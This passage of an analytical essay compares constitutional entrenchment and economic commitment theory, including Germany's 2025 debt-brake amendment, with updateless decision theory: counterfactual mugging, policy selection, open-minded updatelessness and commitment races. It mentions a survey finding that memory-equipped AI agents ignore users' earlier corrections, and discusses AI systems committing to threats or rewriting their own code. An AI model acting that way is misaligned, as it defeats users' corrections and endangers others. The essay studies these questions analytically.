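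Their 2007 draft finds that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and treats ambitious leaders as the main threat. It also finds that constitutions last longer if many people take part in adopting them, if amendment is flexible, and if the text is specific. Ginsburg and Melton add, in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, that constitutions last longer where courts can review laws and the amendment threshold is fairly low. They argue that people will replace a constitution that is too rigid to adapt.

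These findings are correlations between countries. A stable country may be safe with an easy amendment procedure because nobody there plans to abuse it, so copying the procedure might not make another country stable. The US Constitution is also an exception, since it is short, hard to amend and more than 230 years old. A constitution's survival also does not show that it is good, because a bad one can be entrenched too.

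Even if flexibility helps, it may not come from the formal amendment threshold. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton find that the amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", which they measure by how often a country amended its previous constitution. But countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so this measure may partly reflect the rule itself.

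Direct comparisons also suggest that the amendment rule explains only part of the difference in how often countries amend their constitutions. One ranking described in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* has Germany, Japan and the United States tied among the hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, the United States 27 times since 1789, and Japan not once since 1947. A designer who sets a two-thirds threshold therefore does not know how much it will restrict amendments, and it may hardly restrict them if the main parties usually agree.

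### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing, known as the debt brake, into its constitution, which parliament can amend only with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. The debt brake limited the federal government's structural deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions, to 0.35 per cent of GDP, and barred the sixteen states from running one. An emergency clause allowed extra borrowing if a majority of members of the Bundestag, the lower house, voted for it. Using a model in which the governing party is biased towards present spending, Arawatari and Ono (2026) conclude in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules* that suspending a spending rule should take more than a simple majority, which implies that Germany's emergency clause was too lenient.

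Successive governments worked around the limit. In 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow a separate 100-billion-euro fund for the armed forces. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving 60 billion euros of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund.

Germany then needed years of spending on rearmament and worn-out infrastructure, which the emergency clause did not suit. The election of February 2025 left the centrist parties without two-thirds of the seats in the next Bundestag. As Social Europe's *Germany Ditches Debt Brake* explains, they therefore had to act before the old Bundestag dissolved. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, the new Bundestag could have passed the change only with votes from the far-right AfD or The Left, both of which opposed it.

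On 18 March the outgoing Bundestag approved the amendment by 512 votes to 206, when 489 were needed. The upper house approved it three days later with 53 of its 69 votes. The change exempts defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit and creates a 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate investment. It also lets the states borrow 0.35 per cent of GDP between them, although RANE's *The Economic Impact of Germany's Debt Brake Reform* (2025) notes that many must first change their own laws.

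The Greens were not going to be in the new government, but their votes were essential. They rejected the first version, and the bill changed significantly after talks with them, according to Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025). Their condition was that 100 billion euros of the fund go to the energy transition, according to reporter.gr's *Γερμανία*, a Greek news report. Buchanan and Tullock predicted that groups with a veto would demand concessions like this, although the Greens could also claim to be protecting their voters.

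Supporters of entrenchment can say that the rule held for sixteen years and was amended within weeks of a large shock. But the amendment passed so quickly only because a parliament that voters had already replaced was still sitting. Opponents asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session, but it refused. Norway's procedure would have prevented such a quick vote, since one parliament proposes an amendment and only the next, after an election, can vote on it. Like Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay, this stops officials from changing a rule to suit the moment. It would probably have kept Germany's old limit in place, because the amendment's supporters lacked the votes in the new Bundestag.

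The two-thirds requirement now protects the exemptions as well. In 2026 the research institute IW estimated that 86 per cent of the fund's new borrowing had not gone to additional investment, and another institute, ifo, estimated 95 per cent, according to reporter.gr. The government also appointed a fifteen-member commission to reform the debt brake. *Expertenkommission legt zwei Reformmodelle für Schuldenbremse vor*, a news agency report from July 2026, puts government debt at 63.5 per cent of GDP and rising towards 80. The commission's stricter members wanted the ratio to fall every year, while others wanted more room for investment. They could not agree on a single plan, and n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that the finance minister would receive three plans.

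## How early an updateless agent should fix its policy

A constitution binds later governments because they may lack the votes to amend it. An updateless agent needs no such obstacle, because it follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of information even if something else now looks better. Its designer has to choose that earlier state, much as the drafters of a constitution choose how many votes an amendment needs.

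### The request for $100

The standard example is from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

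Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just loses $100. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that costs them $1,000 if they refuse. Nesov rules this out by having you learn about the game only after the coin has landed.

If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whatever your policy, then paying is the better policy as long as 10,000(2r − 1) is more than 100. Omega therefore needs to be right only more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

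The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of the two most common theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, would refuse to pay Omega when asked but see the value of agreeing beforehand. It compares this inconsistency to the one that present bias produces. In Omega's game, however, the agent's tastes never change. It refuses because it now knows the coin landed tails and no longer gives any weight to heads. A planner of the kind Strotz described would foresee the refusal and expect to gain nothing from the game, but would still gladly become someone who pays.

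Opponents of paying argue that the $10,000 will never exist, so the payment buys nothing. Supporters sometimes reply with a variant in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 ahead, and people who refuse always get nothing. The variant makes a stronger case for paying than the original game does, because in the original everyone Omega asks for money would be richer if they refused. Paying in the original game makes sense only if the agent should still give some weight after the toss to its judgement from before it, just as the council had to give some weight in August to its spring judgement.

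Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned this idea into a general method. He treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sense data as input and chooses an output. The agent considers the consequences of the program giving each output for that input, including the effects on anything that copies or predicts the program. In Omega's game, outputting "pay" after tails makes it more likely that Omega predicted payment, which raises the agent's expected winnings from heads. The agent still counts those winnings after seeing tails, so it pays.

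### What "early" means

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version of the method as a formula. The agent considers every policy f, where a policy is a complete list of outputs for all possible inputs, and calculates

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E).

E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to that history if it adopts policy f, and U(E) is how much it values that history. The agent picks the policy with the highest total of M(f, E) × U(E) over all histories, and when an input arrives it looks up the matching output.

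The calculation uses no input, so an agent with unlimited computing power gets the same answer today or in ten years. "Early" therefore refers to what the agent treats as known when it compares policies. Suppose the agent has seen a blurred photograph of Omega's coin. If it judges policies from a state in which it is 75 per cent sure of tails, paying is worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.75 × $100 = $2,425. At 99 per cent, paying is still worth $1. The agent will refuse only if it judges from a state in which it is almost certain of tails. Similarly, the two farmers who shared a harvest lost most of their insurance in going from strong suspicion to certainty.

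A policy fixed early can still respond to evidence. In an example of Dai's, an agent draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, stating the probability of red before each draw. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If it always says one-half, its total score is −10. The best policy is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which gives a total of −7.98 whatever the order of the draws. An ordinary agent that updates its beliefs after each draw would state the same probabilities. Dai's agent adopts a contingent rule, which requires it to act as if it had not seen the evidence only in cases like Omega's.

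If the agent could think of every possibility, give each a sensible probability and calculate without limit, it could never fix its policy too early. It could already work out the best response to any later news from its earliest state, for the same reason that a costless contingent rule sacrifices nothing. The reasons to use a later state are defects in the early one, such as unfinished calculations, missing possibilities or odd probabilities.

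The best policy in Omega's game depends on such probabilities too. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If z is the prior chance that you will meet this being instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − z) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000z. Paying is better only if z is below about 33 per cent. Another reader replied that you know Omega exists once it is standing in front of you. But an updateless agent judges the policy using the probabilities it had before the meeting, when z can be little more than a guess.

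### Choosing a policy halfway through thinking

A mathematical fact can take the place of the coin flip. Omega could ask for money if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and pay out if it is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can treat it as a fair coin, but an agent that has calculated it knows the outcome. How early the agent fixes its policy then depends on how much reasoning it has done by that point.

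Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a method for such cases. It uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves the longer it runs. An agent that will think for n steps chooses a policy after a smaller number, f(n), using its beliefs at that point. Each policy is a program that turns the agent's final beliefs into an action. The early beliefs therefore determine how the agent will use what it learns later. They may leave it almost full discretion, since one available policy is to take whichever action looks best at the end.

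If f(n) steps are too few to work out the digit of pi, the agent's early beliefs give each side an even chance, and it chooses to pay. If they are enough, it knows the answer and refuses. Demski's method also handles a predictor with less computing power than the agent. This predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave behind a smaller prize next to it. An agent that can simulate the predictor sees what is in the box before it acts, so it does better by taking both prizes, and a predictor that expects this leaves the box empty. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor can follow the reasoning that led to it. The agent then predictably takes only the box and finds the money inside.

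An agent that chooses its policy early doesn't always choose to pay. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of striking your house, and a predictor sends you a letter demanding $100 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has struck, or you will pay. People who would pay receive the letter 99 per cent of the time, so they lose $99 on average. People who would refuse receive it only when the disaster has struck. Both groups face the same chance of disaster, so an agent choosing early would refuse.

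Choosing f is hard because an agent that stops too late already has the information it would have been better to ignore, while one that stops too early still has unreliable beliefs and may commit to a foolish policy. Demski accepts that an agent willing to treat easier calculations as coin tosses must also take crazier possibilities seriously. He found no principled way to choose f, called the method "a dirty trick", and gave an example that the method fails to solve for any f that keeps growing. A commenter on his post wrote that an AI system that ignores too much may hand control to beings that people do not think exist, and one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere.

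Another comment asks why the agent should not use an even earlier state, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the state at f(n). The agent could, but it would then have to justify f(f(n)). A related idea is to let the early stage keep learning, but more slowly than the agent as a whole. The agent then keeps each policy for a long time but can eventually replace it. This limits the damage from a bad start but gives up some of the benefit of permanent commitment.

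### Why an agent can't have both benefits

An agent would do better still if it could have the full benefit of information and the full benefit of ignoring it. It cannot get both by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, other agents can predict how each fact will change its behaviour, so it loses the advantage of ignoring those facts. Otherwise, the agent has in effect made the decision from an early state, without the benefit of the information.

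An agent can avoid this choice if it knows how each fact will be useful. If it expects a quiz host to ask about the digit of pi, it can plan to work out the digit for the quiz, forget it, and pay Omega if asked. This is a contingent rule with one clause for the quiz and one for Omega. The trade-off exists because agents usually can't list the situations they will face, which is also why real planners can't write complete contingent rules.

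A common reply is that an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because its policy already specifies the reaction its earlier self would have wanted. The urn example supports this reply. But someone still has to decide in advance which facts should affect which actions, using beliefs that may be wrong. Two updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, and neither will revise its policy when they meet.

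Another proposal is to ignore observations, such as how a coin fell, but to use the results of all one's own calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It will refuse Omega's request when the coin is replaced by a digit of pi that it has worked out, and the proposal's supporters accept that loss because they expect such games to be rare. However, other agents may draw the line between observations and calculations differently, and could take advantage of an agent that always acts on its latest thoughts.

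### Possibilities that come to mind later

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of something that its prior left out. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict what she will do. She loses nothing if she dares and it swerves, 1 if she swerves and it dares, and 10 if they crash.

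The predictor will dare if Alice's policy is to swerve when she sees it dare, and will swerve if her policy is to dare regardless. So she does best to dare regardless, unless the predictor may be a "crazy" type that dares whatever she does. If the prior probability of this type is p, she loses 10p on average by daring regardless and 1 by swerving when the predictor dares. She should plan to swerve if p is above one-tenth.

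Now suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She settles on daring regardless of what the predictor does, sees the predictor dare, and only then thinks of the crazy type. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps to the plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have held at the start, which Macé and colleagues call time 0, had it known of this possibility. It then follows whichever of the still available policies is best under that prior.

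Alice doesn't update this revised prior on the predictor's daring. If she decides that p should have been 5 per cent, she still dares, because she would have lost 0.5 on average by daring and 1 by swerving. She then crashes, since only a crazy predictor would dare against someone with her policy. If she thinks both types should have been equally likely, she swerves. An ordinary agent would swerve in both cases. An open-minded updateless agent still accepts some terrible outcomes to preserve its bargaining position, but only those that its early self would have accepted if better informed.

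Open-mindedness also makes Alice exploitable. If a normal predictor knows that she will swerve once she has thought of the crazy type, it can dare in order to make her think of it. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues consider a version that revises its plan except when doing so would allow such exploitation. In this game that version always dares, and it loses 5 on average if the two types are equally likely. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version, and prove that no agent can always avoid exploitation and always have the best policy by its revised prior.

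One critic objected that Alice cannot expect to become more worried about crazy predictors, because a rational person who expected that would already be more worried. This is true of possibilities she has considered, but she had no probability for this one. The proposal is vague about which prior she "should have held". One popular principle is to give the new possibility some probability and keep the relative odds of the old ones. Macé and colleagues point out that this fails when the new idea is itself evidence about the old ones. Woodford's timeless perspective has a similar weakness when a central bank adopts a new model.

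Macé and colleagues give three reasons why an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Staying open may take more computation. The agent may expect to develop beliefs or preferences it would not endorse now, which is also why a saver locks money away. Or others may find a closed mind easier to predict and therefore give way to it, as the seller gives way to Schelling's buyer because of his bet.

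### Racing to commit

The advantage of being predictable gives agents a reason to stop thinking early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that care only about the consequences of each choice. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. Whoever commits first gets most of the gain, so each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have done.

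Here too, "first" refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. Even thinking carefully about an opponent can reveal a commitment that leaves an agent no good option but to yield. In Kokotajlo's view, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it is tempting to do it immediately. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

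His main example involves two AI systems that each adopt a policy of punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the second system can use no more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so the first gets 66.7 and the second 33.3. If the first has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 116.7, and they fight.

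The strength of the pressure depends on what each agent believes about the other. Suppose both agents face Alice's losses, and if both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each loses 0.5 on average. If an agent thinks its rival has committed with probability q, it expects to lose 10q by committing blindly and q + 0.5(1 − q) by waiting. Committing is better only if q is below about 5 per cent. An agent that has heard of commitment races should suspect that its rival has too, which weakens the reason to rush. If all agents understood this, each might commit about 5 per cent of the time, and both would do so only about once in 360 meetings. But this result requires accurate beliefs about the rival, and Kokotajlo worries about agents that commit before they have any.

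Kokotajlo also considers the objection that intelligent systems would see the danger coming. He replies that each one gains by committing early, even though all of them would gain from thinking longer. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He answers that a machine, unlike a person, may be able to bind itself by changing its own code. He adds that people do make threats and get into costly fights, especially where there is no law. He says he isn't certain the problem is large.

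*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can resist pressure by committing before it simulates its opponent. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, weaker claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed policy keeps the overlap from causing a disaster.

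Alice can also limit the damage by giving in only some of the time. Suppose the predictor faces the same losses as Alice and can predict the probability that she will dare. If Alice dares 11 times in 100 after seeing it dare, a normal predictor expects to lose 1.1 by daring and 1 by swerving, so it swerves. The table shows her average result for different prior probabilities that the predictor is the crazy type.

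| Policy if the predictor dares | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −0.10 | −1.00 | −5.00 |
| Dare 11 times in 100 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Always swerve | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The mixed policy does at least as well as either pure policy in every column, but it relies on a predictor that can see the odds. If the predictor dares anyway, Alice loses 1.99, about twice as much as if she always swerved.

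### What the economic models suggest

Kydland and Prescott's argument gives an updateless agent a reason to ignore news only if someone else's earlier choice depended on what they expected the agent to do. Nobody's choices depend on how the agent predicts the balls in an urn, so its policy there should let it use everything it sees. Where expectations matter, the agent gains nothing by fixing its policy from a standpoint earlier than the moment when the other party formed them. If Omega made its prediction by studying you as you were before you had heard of updateless choice, and did not foresee that you would take it up, paying now is like adopting the timeless rule in the middle of a slump, because in both cases you follow a policy that nobody was counting on.

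In the models of waiting, an agent should delay a commitment that it may regret, unless the expected loss from delay is greater than the expected loss from committing now. Suppose Alice could learn the predictor's type before settling her policy. If she commits now to dare, her expected loss is 10p, where p is the probability that the predictor is crazy. If she waits, she loses 1 if the predictor is crazy, and 1 if a normal predictor dares before she settles her policy, which happens with probability d. Waiting is better if 9p is greater than (1 − p)d. With p at 5 per cent, she should wait unless d is above 47 per cent, and with p at 1 per cent, unless it is above 9 per cent. Her information must also come from a source that the predictor can't control, such as a record of how it treated other drivers. Seeing the predictor dare isn't enough, because a normal predictor can also dare whenever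 that benefits it.

Haubrich and Ritter's government waited for a calm year before adopting a rule. An updateless agent can likewise put off its bargaining commitments, because a policy fixed early can require the agent to keep learning about a subject before deciding anything about it.

Insurance, by contrast, is a reason to commit early, because the chance to insure disappears as news arrives. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to two great powers, either of which might use advanced AI to gain control of almost all future resources. In its example, the winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each power's utility is the logarithm of its resources. At even odds, each would accept as little as 100 certain units instead of the gamble, and an equal split would give it 5,000. The table extends the example to other odds.

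| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The gain from a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer, and the stronger side stops accepting an equal split once its chance of winning reaches about 92 per cent. Forethought also describes deals that depend on philosophical questions. For example, two people could agree that one will pay the other if long reflection by AI systems concludes that there are objective moral facts. They can make this bet, too, only while they don't know the answer.

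Forethought acknowledges that hasty agreements could do great harm and that the larger deals would be hard to enforce, because a power that expects to win has little to fear from sanctions. It suggests expiry dates, conditions that void a deal, and having the parties grow in step so that no single breach is decisive. An updateless winner would share its gains without enforcement, for the same reason it would pay Omega. But the other side would have to know beforehand that it was dealing with such an agent.

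Models of partial commitment suit an agent that partly trusts its later judgement. Rogoff's slightly stricter banker and the cap on a division's budget both provided most of the benefit of a rule with little loss of flexibility. Alice's mixed policy similarly needs only a small chance of daring to deter a normal predictor. Her open-minded policy is closer to an escape clause and has the weakness Obstfeld found in such clauses, because a predictor that expects her to use it has a reason to create the conditions for it.

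An agent that doubts its early beliefs can compare policies under several priors instead of one, as economists did when they tested monetary rules in rival models. Always daring is best if Alice is certain that no crazy predictors exist, but it does badly if even one predictor in ten is crazy. The mixed policy does almost as well in the first case and much better in the second. In Omega's game, paying is the better policy for any z up to a third, so an agent with only a rough idea of z can safely adopt it if it is confident that z is well below a third.

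An updateless agent could let its current thinking change its policy only for situations that arise after some delay, and keep the old policy for any encounter already under way, much as Norway makes a constitutional amendment wait for the next parliament. Demski's f(n) has a similar effect across a series of problems, because each new problem gets a policy based on slightly better beliefs, though never on the latest ones. The delay has to be longer than an opponent would need to plant an idea and profit from it. If it is much longer, the agent keeps acting on mistakes it has already found.

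## Where economic models fail to describe updateless agents

Economists' advice about when to commit applies to an updateless agent only as far as their assumptions hold for it. Most of their models assume that the planner's later self will want something different, that a rule can't refer to everything the later self knows, that someone can enforce the rule, and that the planner knows how likely each shock is. An ideal updateless agent violates most of these assumptions, while an agent with limited computing power violates fewer.

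### The source of conflict

In the savings model, the later self always wants to spend more than the earlier self would like. An updateless agent has the same goal throughout. Its earlier and later stages disagree only about how much weight to give to events that didn't happen, and only if its choice after one event affects its payoff after another.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, says that updating on a coin toss resembles a change of goals, because the agent stops caring about the world where the coin landed the other way. If so, the counterpart of the saver's β in Omega's game is the weight the agent still gives to heads relative to tails. The agent pays the $100 as long as this weight is above one-hundredth, because the prize is $10,000. An agent that updates fully gives heads zero weight, so it refuses.

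Soto does not mention the savings model, and comparing that model with an updateless agent does not justify a rule like the model's minimum. The saver always errs towards spending, so a limit on one side is enough. An updateless agent at an early stage wants its later stage to give up more money in Omega's game but concede less in Chicken, and a single limit cannot achieve both.

Kydland and Prescott's government is a closer match, because its goal never changes. It abandons its plan once people have formed their expectations, just as an agent refuses to pay Omega once Omega has made its prediction. But in the inflation example, a trusted central bank has a loss of 1 in a year without shocks, compared with 1.5 under discretion, so it sees the benefit of its promise in every such year. An agent that pays Omega is $100 poorer than one that refuses, and the benefit of its policy comes only in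 a world that did not occur. The economic case for keeping a promise is therefore easier to accept than the case for paying Omega.

### Private shocks

Head office needed a cap on the division's budget because only the manager knew how much the division needed. An updateless agent's early stage chooses a policy that can depend on anything the later stage observes. The later stage has no reason to misreport its observations, because it is the same program computing the same policy. The early stage can therefore require a budget equal to the need, which gives a loss of zero instead of the 0.042 under the best cap.

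Information can still be private from other people. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is high. Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on high cards and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one-half and she loses 25 cents. An ordinary agent holding a low card would show it, whereas an updateless agent keeps it hidden.

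By the same logic, a central bank that the public knew to be updateless would need no cap on inflation. In the example based on Athey and colleagues' model, it would follow the best contingent rule even though nobody else could see its information, and its loss would be 0.307, compared with 0.375 under the cap. This is an inference from their formulas, and it fails if the public can't tell an updateless bank from one that only claims to be.

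### Enforcement

A saver can commit to a plan by using a locked account, and courts, voters or lenders may hold a government to its policy. The theory of updateless agents usually assumes that the agent follows its policy. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine part of this assumption by asking when an agent would not want to rewrite its own decision procedure.

They prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, as long as the world responds only to its outward behaviour. The agent could always behave the same way without the rewriting and do equally well. They find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation fixes every action and no stage of the agent has to trust another.

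An agent that chooses one action at a time may have good reason to distrust its other choices. In one example, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses red the other time is more than two-thirds, it will press red, although always pressing green is the best policy. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to plan both choices together.

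Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and then prove that the agent would not modify itself. They also assume that the agent knows it will use the same procedure later, and that it can value a later choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also allow the agent to rewrite only one of its responses at a time.

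An agent that does not want to change its policy may still fail to follow it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, cites a finding that these agents usually violate a user's earlier correction even after retrieving it. The proposed remedy is to make the agent pass a set of checks before it can complete a task, which is ordinary enforcement.

The loss from unreliable compliance depends on how other parties respond to it. Suppose an agent pays Omega with probability p, and Omega predicts by running a simulation that pays with the same probability. The policy is worth $4,950p, so an agent that complies half the time gets half the benefit. The central bank that kept its promise half the time got 60 per cent of the benefit. In Chicken, daring 11 times in 100 was enough to deter a normal predictor, so an agent that complies only that often with a policy of always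 daring gets the full benefit. These examples suggest that an agent that deters others with the threat of a large loss can tolerate much more unreliability than one that needs to look trustworthy.

### Known probabilities

Most of the economic models take the distribution of shocks as given and correct. A central bank can at least estimate it from past data. An updateless agent judges rare or unique encounters from its prior, and later evidence does not necessarily correct its mistakes.

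*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates the danger with a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If an agent's prior gives this world a probability of one-half and the reward is $6,000, refusing is worth $3,000 on average and paying is worth $2,475, so the agent refuses. It still refuses after years on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it judges its policy as if it had not yet learned which world it is in. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and such a prior contains many worlds like this one.

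Demski considers a rule under which the agent eventually updates on every fact, but only after a delay. He imagines an Omega that returns every week with the same offer about the same coin toss. Before the toss, paying forever looks as good as paying once, but an agent that eventually updates will stop. Ignoring discounting, an agent that stops after 100 weeks has paid $10,000 if the coin landed tails and would have received $1 million if it had landed heads. It gives up $4,950 of expected value for each later week.

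An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that any such agent would want to rewrite itself to remain updateless. Demski replies that this is true only if the agent trusts its prior. He describes an AI system that is unsure which of two priors represents what people believe. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to one of them, people would want the system to find out which prior is correct and use it. This requires a standard for which prior is correct, and he doesn't claim to have one.

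He also suggests treating the agent's hypotheses as parties that bargain over a policy, so that a hypothesis demanding too many sacrifices from the others gets less weight. He presents this only as a sketch. Bargaining would make the agent's problem more like writing a constitution than like saving, because the parties would have different interests.

A prior may also omit a possibility altogether. Critics said that an agent gives up value by revoking a commitment. Macé and colleagues answered that the agent loses nothing by the standard of the prior it now thinks it should have held, and that it is deferring to a later self who is aware of more. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disputes the common view that standard Bayesian theory can't accommodate new possibilities. If she is right, the agent can revise its beliefs within that theory, but it still has to decide whether to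 keep its earlier commitments.

### When the later stage is the better thinker

In the models so far, the later stage has seen more than the early stage but has not reasoned better. An updateless agent may also want to treat unknown mathematical facts as coin tosses, as in the game about a digit of pi. Garrabrant (2017) argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* that this is a different and much harder task.

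If the agent learns only by observation, its first stage reasons as well as any later stage. The first stage can choose a policy that lists an action for each observation, and the later stages can follow the list without thinking. If the agent also learns by reasoning, its later stages reason better than the first. The first stage can't list an action for every conclusion they might reach, because it doesn't yet understand those conclusions. The list would also be too long, since covering every combination of answers to just 300 yes-or-no questions would take more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The first stage therefore has to choose a complicated program for the later stages to run.

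In Garrabrant's terms, an agent that ignores only observations hands control to a simple policy it understands, but one that also ignores its later reasoning has to hand control to a more powerful agent it does not understand. He calls the second case robust delegation, in which a limited agent, usually a person, tries to get a stronger one, usually an AI system, to act on its behalf.

Demski and Garrabrant describe robust delegation as a special kind of principal–agent problem in which both agents have all the power, the first because it designs its successor and the successor because it is far more intelligent. Head office faced an easier problem. It did not know the division's need, but it could work out the best cap because it knew the range of possible needs, the size of the manager's bias and what each budget meant. Garrabrant's early stage may know none of the corresponding facts about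 its successor.

An updateless agent's own early beliefs are also a poor guide. A logical inductor's probabilities work like share prices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the prices must be set so that no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk as proofs gradually reveal which statements are true. This constrains the prices in the long run, but Demski and colleagues note that the early ones can be almost anything. They call such an agent's prior "terrible" because the agent has not yet had time to think.

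### Whether logical updatelessness is possible

To play the game about pi, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if a digit that is actually odd were even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether this has a definite answer. An advanced reasoner can calculate the digit in many ways, some of them indirect or disguised. Omega has to alter all of these calculations consistently, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

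If Omega alters only the obvious calculations, the result depends on how the agent thinks. Suppose two agents know the digit and have the same policy, but one calculates the digit in a way that Omega's changes miss. In Omega's imagined world, that agent still believes the true digit, realises it is in a simulation, and pays. The other believes the altered digit and refuses. Omega therefore rewards only the first. The proofs in *Understanding Trust* exclude this case by assuming that the world responds only to what the agent does.

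Attempts to build such agents have had limited success. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a construction that was meant to make the agent ignore the results of its own calculations, but instead made it ignore which logical theory was true. Soto and Demski designed an agent that learns mathematical facts over time, but their framework did not specify which facts it should use. Demski and colleagues say the resulting version was not very good. Soto also mentions unpublished work in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and eventually do well, but only if few facts are harmful to learn.

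An agent may need to ignore less information than the ideal theory implies, which is one reason for optimism. In an example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Omega pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. An earlier clue, equally likely to be 1 or 0, matches the bit three times out of four. An agent that always pays expects $0.50. An agent that pays only when the clue is 1 expects $0.63, because the game loses money on average when the clue is 0. So the agent should use the clue, as long as Omega holds the clue fixed when it imagines the other outcome. If Omega also imagines a different clue, the agent should choose its policy as if it had not seen the clue.

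Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a biased coin that the agent may watch before the game. Their published result supports the inference from Kydland and Prescott that the agent needs to ignore only what the other party did not take into account.

### Bounded agents

A defender of the economic comparison can accept all these objections and reply that they apply mainly to an ideal agent. Demski and colleagues say that nobody can build a powerful agent by having it choose every response in a single calculation. Demski and Garrabrant add that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its environment cannot do. An agent that can't write a full policy has the same difficulty as Battigalli and Maggi's contract writers, for whom every clause has a cost. It has to choose which situations get a specific instruction,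 which get a rigid one, and which to leave to its later judgement.

The case for a cap also returns in a weaker form. A later insight that the early stage can't understand is like a private shock, because the early stage can't write a rule that refers to it. But head office would have no reason to cap an unbiased manager's budget. An agent that is sure its later stages will pursue the same goal should therefore leave them free, except where other people's expectations matter.

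Suppose instead that the early stage thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its successor will have a bias of 0.5. Complete freedom then has an expected loss of 0.050, which a cap of about 0.78 reduces to 0.026. Macé and colleagues gave a similar fear as a reason to become closed-minded. But the calculation requires the early stage to understand the budgets and estimate the possible bias, which Garrabrant's early stage may not be able to do.

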